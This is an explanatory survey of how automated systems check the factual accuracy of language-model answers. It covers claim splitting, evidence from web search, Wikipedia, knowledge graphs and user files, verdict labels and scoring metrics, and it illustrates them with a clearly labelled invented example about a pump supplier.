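# Combining web search, Wikipedia, knowledge graphs and user files to check the factual accuracy of language-model output

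## What does it take to check a model's answer against evidence?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, can write fluent text that is factually wrong. Automated fact-checking compares that text with evidence from outside the model. A program splits the answer into individual statements and searches for evidence on each one, and then a second model checks whether the evidence supports the statement. The evidence may come from web search, Wikipedia, a knowledge graph (a database of facts) or the user's own files. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) reviews 199 papers and describes such systems as support for human decisions rather than as autonomous judges of truth.

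The method began with claims written by people. For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering statements from Wikipedia, and annotators also checked the claims against the opening sections of its pages. Like modern systems, the baseline program found documents, picked out sentences and classified the claim. It reached the right verdict on 50.91% of claims, but on only 31.87% when it also had to produce the right evidence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied the procedure to model output, scoring biographies fact by fact. Systems that use several sources also date from 2023, starting with FLEEK, which draws on a knowledge graph and the web. *MEDICO* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) added Wikipedia and uploaded files. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (Gong, 2026) uses web pages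 to fill the gaps in a knowledge graph.

### Four sources and one invented answer

Web search covers pages across the internet, but most checkers read only the snippets, the short extracts shown with each search result. Of the four sources, it is the most likely to include last week's news, but it also returns a lot of irrelevant, outdated or wrong material. Wikipedia is broad, edited and fairly consistent with itself, and checkers usually search a stored copy split into passages of a fixed length. A knowledge graph such as Wikidata stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, for example (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw), so a program can look up a single fact without extracting it from prose. User files are documents the user uploads, such as a contract or a staff handbook, and they may contain facts that no public source has.

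One source is rarely enough to check an answer, as an invented example shows. An employee of a water utility asks a chatbot about a supplier, Tarnbeck Pumps. The chatbot answers that the company's founder, Elin Marsk, is from Aarhus, that the company made farm machinery before it switched to pumps in 1974, that Paul Derry runs it, and that its contract with the utility ends on 30 June 2027.

| Claim (invented) | Source that settles it | What the source holds | Verdict |
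|---|---|---|---|
| The birthplace of Elin Marsk, founder of Tarnbeck Pumps, is Aarhus. | Knowledge graph | The triple (Elin Marsk, place of birth, Aarhus) | Supported |
| Tarnbeck Pumps made farm machinery before it turned to pumps in 1974. | Wikipedia | A passage on the company's early years | Supported |
| Paul Derry is the current chief executive of Tarnbeck Pumps. | Web search | A news report that Nadia Okoye replaced Derry last week | Refuted |
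| The utility's contract with Tarnbeck Pumps ends on 30 June 2027. | User's file | A clause in the signed contract with that date | Supported |

A checker with only last month's copy of Wikipedia could still confirm the company's history. It probably couldn't settle Marsk's birthplace if she has no page of her own, or the contract date, which no encyclopedia prints. More dangerously, it would accept the false claim that Derry is chief executive, because the old copy still lists Derry in that role.

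### From the answer to the evidence

The checker splits the answer first, because a single sentence can be partly right. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information in the average ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. How finely to split is less clear. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. This obviously makes two claims, but a program looking for the "smallest" claims could also extract "California exists". In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) tested older splitting methods and found that one produced an average of 22.92 claims per text and another 1.66. They trained their own splitter partly on whether a judge given its claims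 reached the right verdict, and it averaged 8.14.

Some sentences contain nothing to check, so *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims about events or states in the real world and leaves out advice, opinion and fiction. It found about two such claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies and 0.03 per sentence in its short stories. Current models split factual prose into claims well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the original answers and found one factual error and three omissions.

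They also found claims that did not stand alone. "Paul Derry runs it" is useless as a search query until "it" is replaced with "Tarnbeck Pumps". Missing circumstances are harder to spot than unclear pronouns. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a podcast on electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. Cut down to "John Smith supports government regulations", the claim still seems complete. But a search may find Smith opposing regulation in health care, and the judge may then reject the claim even though its source sentence was accurate. They therefore test a claim's wording by adding all the context that the original text offers, checking both versions, and seeing whether the verdict changes. A claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount passes, since only one court fits. When the context cannot settle what a sentence means, their extraction program,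 Claimify, drops the sentence, which avoids a misleading verdict but leaves the sentence unchecked. Rewording seems to deserve its own step. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewording claims raised the F1 score (a measure explained below) of the model Gemini-3-Pro by 2 points, and that rewording and splitting claims in separate stages scored 3 points higher than doing both in a single pass.

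The next step is to retrieve evidence, and the simplest way is to use the reworded claim as the search query. Song and colleagues enter it into Google and keep the title, snippet and link of up to ten results. This works better for confirming claims than for refuting them, because refuting evidence may share few words with the claim. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". The sentence that refutes it describes Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island and does not mention Fiji.

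Searching separately for each claim is also wasteful. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier checkers ran 35.9 to 103.7 searches per answer, and that between a quarter and two thirds of the returned links were repeats. The paper's own system groups claims about the same person or event, searches only where the model's confidence is low, and reuses what it finds, and it needed 3.42 searches per answer.

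A first search is designed to be fast and returns more evidence than the judge should read, so many systems add reranking, in which a second model scores each piece for relevance and keeps the best few. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a pipeline that finds likely Wikipedia pages, splits them into passages, reranks the passages and gives the top five to the judge. Five is a common limit, and there is some evidence for keeping it low. Annotators who reviewed Google results collected by Song and colleagues marked the top result as supporting or contradicting the claim 35.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the last result.

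### The three verdicts

The judge, usually a language model and sometimes a smaller trained classifier, compares one claim with its evidence and assigns one of three verdicts. *Supported* means that the evidence confirms every part of the claim. *Refuted* means that the evidence contradicts at least one part. *Not enough information* applies in all other cases, when the evidence leaves some part of the claim open or the pieces of evidence contradict one another.

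A verdict of "refuted" rather than "not enough information" requires stronger evidence than everyday reasoning does. Thorne and colleagues consider the claim "Shakira is Canadian" beside a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer. Under their guidelines, the verdict is "not enough information" because a person can hold two citizenships, although most readers would call the claim refuted. A report that Canada had denied Shakira citizenship would refute it.

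Many checkers report only "supported" and "unsupported", without separating contradicted claims from inconclusive ones. Most "unsupported" claims are unsettled, though the label sounds like "false". Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against Google results, who found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged the last two groups for all later experiments. That made 45% of the claims unsupported, although the evidence contradicted only one in sixteen of those and did not settle whether the rest were true. *VeriGraph* (2026) still instructs its judge to give the same mark, zero, to evidence that is missing, unrelated, contradictory or too weak.

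Merging is tolerable for ranking models on the same questions, but it is a poor basis for telling a user that a sentence is wrong. If the water utility's employee had not uploaded the contract, the correct end date would have been marked unsupported.

An omission can be evidence against a claim if the source would have mentioned the fact had it been true. Min and colleagues examined 30 statements from the search engine Perplexity that annotators had marked as not supported by Wikipedia, and about a quarter were unsupported because something was missing from an entire page. One was that the actress Julia Faye had a part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, which neither her page nor the film's mentions. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. The omission from both pages is a fair reason to doubt the film credit, but an omission would be a weak reason to doubt the donations,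 since an encyclopedia could easily leave them out.

### Factuality and faithfulness

A text is factual if it agrees with the world and faithful if it agrees with a given document. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an answer can't be both. A user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The answer "Paris" is factual but unfaithful to the document, and the faithful answer, "Mars", is false.

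Every check against evidence tests agreement with a source. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends on a source the reader trusts, and they make no claim about a single global truth. A verdict reflects the world only as far as the source is correct and up to date, which is why last month's Wikipedia confirmed Paul Derry. Some evaluations deliberately combine agreement with a given source and factual accuracy. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) checks each claim in a summary against the original document and web evidence together. A correct fact from outside the document therefore doesn't lower the summary's score, but a good score no longer shows that the summary stuck to the document.

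### Measuring the answer, the judge and the search

Three different things need scores, and the same words recur for all of them.

The simplest score for an answer is its *precision*, the share of its claims that the evidence supports. The Tarnbeck answer gets 3/4, or 0.75. A stricter rule, which Magomere and colleagues apply to sentences, passes a text only if every claim in it passes, and there the answer fails. Precision has an obvious weakness: a model can raise it by writing only one safe sentence. Song and colleagues therefore add *recall*, the number of supported claims divided by a target K, with a ceiling of 1. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

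F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. An answer with 8 claims, 6 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75. If K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, is 12, the answer's recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.6.

The score depends on how K is chosen. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims extracted from the answers in a domain, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which adopts their measure, uses the median number of supported claims. If this lowered K to 9, the same answer would score 0.71. The way an answer is split into claims also affects the score, because it determines how many claims the score divides by. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) conclude that results from different splitting policies are not interchangeable, even when the measure has the same name.

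Researchers score the judge by comparing its verdicts with labels they trust. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false, and the judge flags 16 claims as false, 12 of them correctly. Its precision on false claims is 12/16, or 0.75, its recall is 12/20, or 0.60, and its F1 is 0.67. Its accuracy is higher, at 88%, but a judge that marked every claim true would still get 80%. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Truth*, warn of this problem with unevenly distributed labels. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for it by averaging the recall on each class. The judge correctly passed 76 of the 80 true claims, for a recall of 0.95, so its balanced accuracy is 0.775, compared with 0.5 for the judge that marks every claim true. *Macro-F1* averages the F1 of the two classes and is about 0.80 here.

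Zheng and colleagues also report the share of unsupported claims that a judge wrongly accepts, which in this example is 8 of 20, or 40%. On one test set, the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 89.18% of unsupported claims without search, and 41.57% after training to search and weigh evidence. Training and search both contributed to this large improvement. Some of the accepted claims may well have been true, since they were labelled "unsupported", not false.

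Retrieval is measured separately from the judge. *Hit rate* at 5 is the share of claims for which at least one deciding piece of evidence appears among the first five results. *Mean reciprocal rank* also takes into account how high the first such piece ranks. A claim scores 1 if that piece comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on, or 0 if it does not appear, and these scores are averaged over all claims. Suppose a search for the four Tarnbeck claims ranks the deciding evidence first for one claim, second for another and fourth for a third, and misses it for the remaining one. The hit rate at 5 is 3/4, or 0.75, and the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 0)/4, or about 0.44. Even a perfect judge can only answer "not enough information" for the claim whose evidence the search missed.

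## How much of what models say can Wikipedia confirm?

### A frozen copy in small pieces

Most checkers search a stored copy of Wikipedia as it stood on one day. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes such copies for download. A program first reduces the pages to running text. The tool used in *Dense Hierarchical Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021), for example, removes tables, lists and infoboxes, the panels of basic facts beside many articles. This leaves clean prose for the judge but removes some facts along with the tables. Min and colleagues examined the claim that the English cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed, and the evidence for it was in a table of the current squad.

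Next the program cuts the text into passages. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) split every article in the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018 into blocks of 100 words, which made 21,015,324 passages. Many later systems used the same method. But a fixed-length block can end mid-sentence, and neither half of the sentence may be enough to settle a claim. *Dense X Retrieval* (2023) cut only at the ends of sentences and got 41 million passages from 6 million pages. *AfriQA* (2023) let neighbouring passages overlap, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one passage can appear whole in the next.

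The program searches for passages that share words with the claim, or it compares vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. Min and colleagues' checker, FActScore, used vectors. It used a copy of Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, split into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words). It searched only the page of the person the answer was about and gave the judge five passages. Switching to keyword search changed the judge's F1 by less than one point, probably because a single page leaves little to search.

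Using one article per subject also helps keep people with similar names apart, but the checker then misses facts on other pages. For example, Wikipedia's page on the Romanian newspaper *Românul* included the fact that Zamfir Arbore worked there, but Arbore's own page did not.

The main advantage of a frozen copy is that anyone who repeats the check searches the same evidence. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) kept a question-answering system fixed and enlarged only the collection of web pages it searched. Accuracy on 400 questions fell by just 1.5 percentage points, but answers from the two collections agreed in meaning 10.25 points less often than answers from repeated runs on the same collection. A frozen copy prevents this kind of change, but results can still vary for other reasons. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) extracted claims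 from the same answers twice and got identical lists for fewer than half of them.

### Biographies of people who have a page

FActScore is precision measured against one chosen source. For an answer y with the set of claims A(y), and a source C:

f(y) = (1/|A(y)|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every claim a in A(y)

The bracket equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not lower the score. The formula assumes that people can agree on whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the two fit these assumptions reasonably well.

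Researchers asked models about 183 people, all of whom had Wikipedia pages. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58.3% overall, but its score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Either ChatGPT invented more about obscure people, or their pages were too thin to confirm true claims. To find out, the researchers searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about people classed as rare or very rare. They found support for three. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which Google Books listed but Wikipedia did not mention.

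Thirty claims give only a rough rate. The standard error of a share p found in n independent cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.1 × 0.9/30), or 0.055. The usual 95% interval, p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from −0.7% to 20.7%, and a negative share is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. With z = 1.96, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

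By this calculation, 3.5% to 25.6% of the claims that Wikipedia did not support had support elsewhere on the web. About three quarters or more had none.

Amatya and colleagues' larger comparison suggests that Wikipedia misses more. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, write biographies, then checked the claims against both web search results and the person's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Of the roughly 27.6 claims in an average biography, web search supported 12.0 and the Wikipedia article supported 5.5. The article supported two fifths of the claims that the web supported. Of the 22 or so claims that the article did not support, the web supported about seven, or nearly a third, compared with Min and colleagues' 10%.

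The two rates measure different things. Min and colleagues relied on people who could read all of Wikipedia, while Amatya and colleagues used a program that searched one article in windows of 25 words. Two of the researchers later reviewed a sample of the verdicts, reading up to ten passages from each article. Where they agreed, they overturned 22% of the program's "unsupported" verdicts and 24% of its "supported" ones, so some of the evidence the program missed was in the article. The choice of source still matters a great deal when comparing models. Switching from the web to Wikipedia lowered the model's average precision from 35.1% to 14.0% and changed the paper's ranking of training methods.

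### What people ask chatbots about

Everyone in these biography tests had a Wikipedia page. For *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) instead took names from WildChat, a collection of one million real conversations between users and chatbots, and removed those with more than one meaning. For each name they collected the top ten Google results and discarded pages that failed to load or required a login or payment. This left 7,917 subjects, ranging from the Vietnam War to a beer called Lunatic Fridge IPA. For 52% of them, none of the remaining pages came from Wikipedia.

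That figure could be slightly too high, since a subject may have a Wikipedia page that Google did not place in the top ten. It is more likely to be too low, because the researchers dropped every name that was left without a usable web page, and few of those can have had a Wikipedia article.

This result is compatible with FActScore's, because the share of claims that Wikipedia can settle is a product:

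share of claims settled = share of subjects with a page × share of claims about those subjects that the page settles

Min and colleagues chose 183 people who all had Wikipedia pages, so their test of 30 claims examined only what those pages leave out. FEVER relies on Wikipedia even more, since its claims come from Wikipedia itself. Zhao and colleagues measured how many subjects have a page and found that about 48% do. Wikipedia can therefore cover well-known people thoroughly and still have no page for about half of the subjects users ask about.

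The missing half also needs checking the most, because all eight models in the comparison made more errors on subjects without a Wikipedia page than on subjects with one.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, measured both shares for a newer model. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and moving on to the subjects that each article linked to. In a random sample of 1,000 articles, the live Wikipedia had a page for 567 of the subjects. A judge then checked up to ten claims per article against the page and found 68.4% supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% undecided. Wikipedia therefore settled 0.567 × (0.684 + 0.012), or about 39%, of everything the model wrote. The further a subject was from Bush, the less Wikipedia could settle:

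| Links from Vannevar Bush | Subjects with a page | Supported | Refuted | Undecided | Settled, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 79% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 68% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 50% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 39% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 29% |

The supported, refuted and undecided shares cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia page. The last column is the share of subjects with a page multiplied by the combined share of supported and refuted claims.

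Because the refuted share stays near 1%, Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not assert more falsehoods about remote subjects and that evidence about them is lacking. That seems too generous to the model, because the judge would rarely find a sentence that contradicts an invented detail about an obscure person, and so would mark that detail undecided as well. Most of the 30 claims in Min and colleagues' test were like this, with no support in Wikipedia or elsewhere on the web.

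### Gaps by topic and language

Wikipedia's coverage is uneven. Zhao and colleagues found it best for science and history and weaker for new or niche subjects. Saeed and Razniewski also had models write articles about particular topics. Wikipedia had pages for 83.0% of the subjects DeepSeek-V3 wrote about in connection with the US civil rights movement, 75.7% for ancient Babylon and 70.3% for Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. Even where a page existed, the judge left 24.8% of claims on Dutch colonisation undecided, compared with 17.4% on civil rights.

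Language accounts for part of the gap. The English Wikipedia has more than 11 times as many page views as the next largest edition, but the other editions contain many facts that it lacks. According to *WikiGap* (2025), readers tend to assume that the English edition contains everything the others do. A checker that searches only English pages may leave a claim about an Indonesian town undecided even though the Indonesian edition could settle it.

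Searching only a smaller Wikipedia edition can leave claims without evidence. *Multi-FAct* (2024) repeated FActScore's checks using Wikipedias in other languages. Longer articles were more useful, but articles outside English are usually less comprehensive, and many of the people being checked had no article in those editions. It makes sense to search both the English edition and the edition in the language closest to the subject.

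### What Wikipedia's support is worth

A verdict based on Wikipedia is only as reliable as Wikipedia itself, which relies on citations to safeguard its accuracy. An article's opening section, the lead, summarises the body, and the body cites outside sources. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) tested whether the body supports the lead and whether the cited sources support the body, using 1,485 biographies that included those of everyone in FActScore's data.

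The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to split the articles into nearly 50,000 lead claims and about 100,000 body claims. The model searched for evidence for each lead claim in the body of the same article, and for each body claim in the cited source. Body claims came only from sentences that cited something freely available online. The model picked up to three sentences of evidence per claim and rated the support from −1 to 1, with zero or below counting as unsupported. The researchers had first labelled 160 body claims by hand, and the model's agreement with them was only moderate, about the same as their agreement with one another.

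The body of the article did not support 19.3% of the lead claims, and the cited sources did not support 26.5% of the body claims. Of the lead claims, 82% could not be traced to an accessible source because the body sentences that supported them had no citation. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) describes the site's citation policy as often unmet and introduces a program that finds sentences that need a source.

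These percentages measure whether Wikipedia is faithful to its sources, not whether it is factual. Many leads give a date of birth that appears nowhere else in the article, so the date counts as unsupported even if it is correct. An editor may cite a source once for a whole paragraph, which leaves the other sentences without a citation of their own. Many articles also rely on printed books and paywalled newspapers, which Walden and colleagues could not check. The study does show that a claim found in Wikipedia may not appear in the cited source. If a lot depends on the verdict, the checker should open the source as well.

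Contradictions are better evidence about truth, because two contradictory statements cannot both be right. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2024. Their program searched the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting statements and flagged 44 of the facts, and the researchers confirmed 23 of these by hand. The resulting rate is 3.3% (±1.7 points at 99% confidence), though the true rate may be higher because the program can miss conflicts. The paper also ranks topics, with history worst and mathematics among the best. However, its rates for individual topics, from 5.6% to 17.7%, are all well above the overall 3.3% and are hard to reconcile with it.

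When Wikipedia pages contradict each other, a checker's verdict can depend on which page the search finds. One article gives 1515 as the year François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Châtellerault, while a table on another page gives 1492, the year of his birth. More than half of the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues collected were about numbers, and 42% of those involved a difference of just one, often in a year. A checker should therefore hesitate to refute a claim because a single page gives a year that differs by one.

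### Old copies and live pages

An outdated page can do more harm than a missing one, as the claim about Paul Derry showed. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and turned the facts that had changed into questions. Each month produced between 16,896 and 20,453 new questions, a tiny fraction of the more than two billion facts that Semnani and colleagues estimate Wikipedia contains. But the changes were concentrated in certain subjects, with 31% of the questions about sport and 24% about finance. A year-old copy is probably almost as reliable as a new one on a medieval battle, but much less reliable on who runs a company.

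Ouyang and colleagues then tested how outdated passages affect a model's answers. Without any evidence, Llama 3.1 70B declined to answer 62% of the questions and got 29% wrong. When given the outdated passage and an irrelevant one, it got 83% wrong, even though the prompt included the current date and each document's date. The model was answering questions rather than judging claims, and newer models may be more careful. Still, a checker with an old snapshot is in much the same position, since it can find only the outdated passage.

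Researchers still use very old copies of Wikipedia. The main experiments in *HopRefusalBench* (2026) search a snapshot from 2018. When the researchers reran their strongest model with a 2019 copy, each of its five scores changed by less than two points. This is reassuring for that benchmark, whose questions come from data of about the same age, but it doesn't show that a 2018 copy is suitable for checking current chatbot output.

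The alternative is to look up the live page, as Saeed and Razniewski did between January and March 2026. They warn that claims their judge left undecided may become decidable as editors add to the pages, so repeating their check could give different results. Wikipedia keeps every past version of a page at its own permanent address, so a checker can record which version it read and others can check the verdict against the same text. But the live page can also be out of date. If no editor has replaced Derry's name since last week, the live page will be as wrong as the old copy.

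## What does web search add, and what noise comes with it?

A web search could find the change at Tarnbeck Pumps on the day a newspaper reports it, before anyone has updated the company's Wikipedia page. It could also return ten older pages that still name Derry. The evidence the judge receives depends on which query the checker uses, how many results it keeps and whether it opens any of them.

### SAFE and repeated searching

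The best-known web checker is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Google DeepMind released in 2024. It splits an answer into single facts, rewrites each one to stand alone and drops those it labels irrelevant. For each remaining fact, a language model writes a Google query and collects the results, five times by default. SAFE keeps the snippets of the top three results from each search and does not open the pages.

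DeepMind compared SAFE's verdicts with human ratings of about 16,000 facts. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with the human raters 72% of the time. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76, and it cost about a twentieth as much as the raters. DeepMind's paper called this performance "superhuman", but the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that the word might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker.

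The test data are another reason for caution. Song and colleagues point out that DeepMind evaluated SAFE only on the biographies from FActScore, whose annotators had checked each fact against Wikipedia. SAFE searched the whole web, so some of its disagreements with the annotators probably came from the different sources rather than from careless annotation.

If SAFE was right whenever it agreed with the raters, its accuracy would be 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76, or about 93%. An independent test in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) produced a lower figure. Three trained students with access to the whole internet judged 786 facts from 18 biographies, and SAFE matched the majority on 84.48%. With so few biographies, a few unusual ones could have shifted the result. Checking one biography took 28.7 minutes without parallel processing and cost $0.49.

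Searching five times per fact seems excessive. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that SAFE's later searches often returned the same results as its first, and their own checker, which searches Wikipedia before Google, uses a single query. *Verify as You Go* (2026) describes a browser extension for detecting fake news whose F1 score was highest with three rounds of searching on both test sets. The useful number also depends on the model. Zhuang (2025), in *PASS-FC*, found that GPT-4o benefited from a second round while the smaller GPT-4o-mini gained little.

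### Writing the query

Using a claim as the search query tends to return pages that agree with it. A search for "Paul Derry is the current chief executive of Tarnbeck Pumps" will probably favour older pages with Derry's name on them. The query "Tarnbeck Pumps chief executive" doesn't name anyone, so it has a better chance of finding Nadia Okoye. The checker in *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns each claim into several differently worded queries, partly to avoid this bias.

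Even a well-written query can't make up for a claim that lost part of its meaning during extraction. Liu and colleagues had four annotators read 451 facts extracted by SAFE, and 12.68% were incomplete. About half of those were missing a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE extracted only the drop. When annotators restored the missing context in facts from a separate set of answers, 24.9% of the corrected facts received a different verdict. Fewer were supported and more were contradicted, so some of the earlier "supported" verdicts had been for claims that the original answers did not make.

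Zhuang's checker, PASS-FC, adds a date to each claim and a short description of every person or thing it names. It then writes a narrow query and a broad one, using search operators such as quotation marks and restrictions to particular websites. A model chooses which websites to trust and can add up to two more languages. Removing these steps one at a time lowered average accuracy over five test sets slightly, from 76.0% to 74.1% without the dates, 74.4% without the choice of websites and 74.7% without the structured queries. Searching in other languages whenever the checker started a new round raised the average F1 by 1.5 points and added roughly 10% to the running time.

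### What a snippet leaves out

Zhuang tested how many search results a checker should keep, using 100 real-world claims. Keeping more snippets turned up more of the evidence, but the judge's macro-F1 peaked at ten snippets and then fell as noise built up. Song and colleagues' annotators also found results six to nine almost as useful as the first five.

A snippet is a sentence or two long, so it can easily miss a fact that takes a whole page to establish. In an example from Zhao, Liu and colleagues, SAFE marked as unsupported a claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla appeared in numerous plays throughout his career. His Wikipedia page describes his stage work over several paragraphs, but the snippets gave his date of birth and some film titles. Several ended with Google's note "Missing: career plays", which only means that the page lacks those search words.

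Snippets can also run separate facts together. SAFE checked the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. Its searches kept returning a snippet that began "75 wins & 50 nominations. Academy Awards, USA". The 50 nominations covered awards of every kind, but SAFE counted them all as Academy Award nominations and rejected the claim.

Song and colleagues inspected 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers to Reddit questions and its continuations of recent non-fiction books to find out which claims snippets can settle. Their checker had marked half supported and half unsupported. The supported claims read like sentences from an encyclopedia, and a snippet usually repeated them in similar words. One was that Indigenous women in Australia gained full voting rights much later than other women, and a snippet gave the year as 1962.

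The checker marked claims unsupported when the search results did not mention some part of the claim or did not connect its parts. No result directly contradicted any of these claims. One claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era, so the checker marked it unsupported. Settling it would take a better search or a historian's knowledge.

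Other claims were too broad for any single page to confirm. Checking "Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing global landscape" requires drawing a conclusion from many documents, and ten snippets are a poor basis for that. The book continuations contained the most claims of this kind.

The same pattern appears among the 135 claims that Song and colleagues' annotators found inconclusive. Of these, 128 lacked evidence for at least one part, and only seven had conflicting results. A claim's absence from ten snippets is also weaker evidence against it than its absence from an encyclopedia page, because nobody tries to make the snippets cover a subject completely.

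### Opening the page

Some checkers follow the links and read the pages. FIDES, which Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, opens the top five Bing results for each fact. It divides the pages into chunks of four sentences, reranks the chunks and keeps only the best one. Liu and colleagues rank all the paragraphs from the pages they download and give the judge the top five. On average, a GPT-4o answer in their collection contained 84 facts, and checking it meant downloading about 1,867 pages, or 22 per fact.

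Experiments on scientific claims have had mixed results on whether the judge should get the whole document or selected passages. In *DeepSciVerify* (2026), a judge given only a paper's abstract scored 82.2 on micro-F1, a version of F1 that pools all the verdicts. Adding passages that another model had picked from the full text raised the score to 83.3. A run in which GPT-5.4 received the full text scored 79.1.

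*PaperAsk* (2025) found a large benefit from full text. Chatbots that checked claims against papers through their ordinary web interfaces failed 12–18% of the time, compared with 1–3% when the researchers supplied the complete paper. The chatbots usually read the abstract first and opened the rest only if the abstract seemed insufficient. They also turned to other sources even when the researchers had given them the right paper's address. The two results are compatible if the main danger is stopping too early. Opening the document protects against that, and selecting passages then removes a lot of irrelevant text before the judge reads it.

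### The same facts on stored pages and on the live web

Liu and colleagues measured how much a live search adds to a stored collection of web pages. They took 200 answers by two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-32B. Half the questions came from real conversations with chatbots and half from Reddit forums on subjects such as science and history. The researchers checked each of the 22,582 facts in the answers first against stored pages and then with live Google searches.

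| Questions | Model | Supported, stored | Supported, live | Undecided, stored | Undecided, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | Llama | 68% | 78% | 28% | 14% |
| Chatbot users | Qwen | 60% | 76% | 38% | 18% |
| Reddit | Llama | 56% | 72% | 41% | 22% |
| Reddit | Qwen | 69% | 81% | 28% | 15% |

Live search roughly halved the share of facts left undecided. The share rated "supported" rose by 10 to 16 percentage points, while the share rated "contradicted" rose by only one to four. The extra evidence therefore mostly confirmed facts that the stored pages had left open, and exposed few new errors. It also narrowed Llama's lead over Qwen on the chatbot users' questions, from eight points with stored pages to two with live search.

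The age of the stored pages may have had little to do with the gain. Those pages were collected while checking other answers to the same questions, written by stronger models or Reddit users. The live searches targeted the facts being judged, so at least part of the gain must come from more relevant searches. No human checked these verdicts, and some of the added "supported" verdicts could be mistakes. Even after a live search that opened the pages, between 14% and 22% of the facts remained undecided.

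### Four kinds of noise

Irrelevant results are the most common kind of noise and usually the least harmful. One of SAFE's searches about Gasalla's stage career returned a description of a television show in which celebrities have lunch with the presenter Mirtha Legrand. A good judge will ignore this result, but it still takes up space that useful evidence could have filled.

Mix-ups between things that share a name are harder to notice because the evidence seems to fit. *City of Men* is the title of both a television series and a film, and even human annotators working for Zhao, Liu and colleagues disagreed about the statement "City of Men is a TV series". A checker that finds only pages about the film may reject the statement. PASS-FC therefore adds a description of each name to the claim.

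Outdated pages can support a claim that is no longer true. Zhuang gives the example of a Universal Studios park whose zone based on the film *Madagascar* was gone by the end of 2024, though many older pages still describe it. A page can also be too new for the claim. According to the statistics PASS-FC found, the United States had 93 working nuclear reactors in 2023 and 94 in 2024. A claim that it had 94 in 2023 is therefore false, but a search without a date is likely to find current pages that seem to confirm it. The checker has to match the date of the evidence to the date of the claim.

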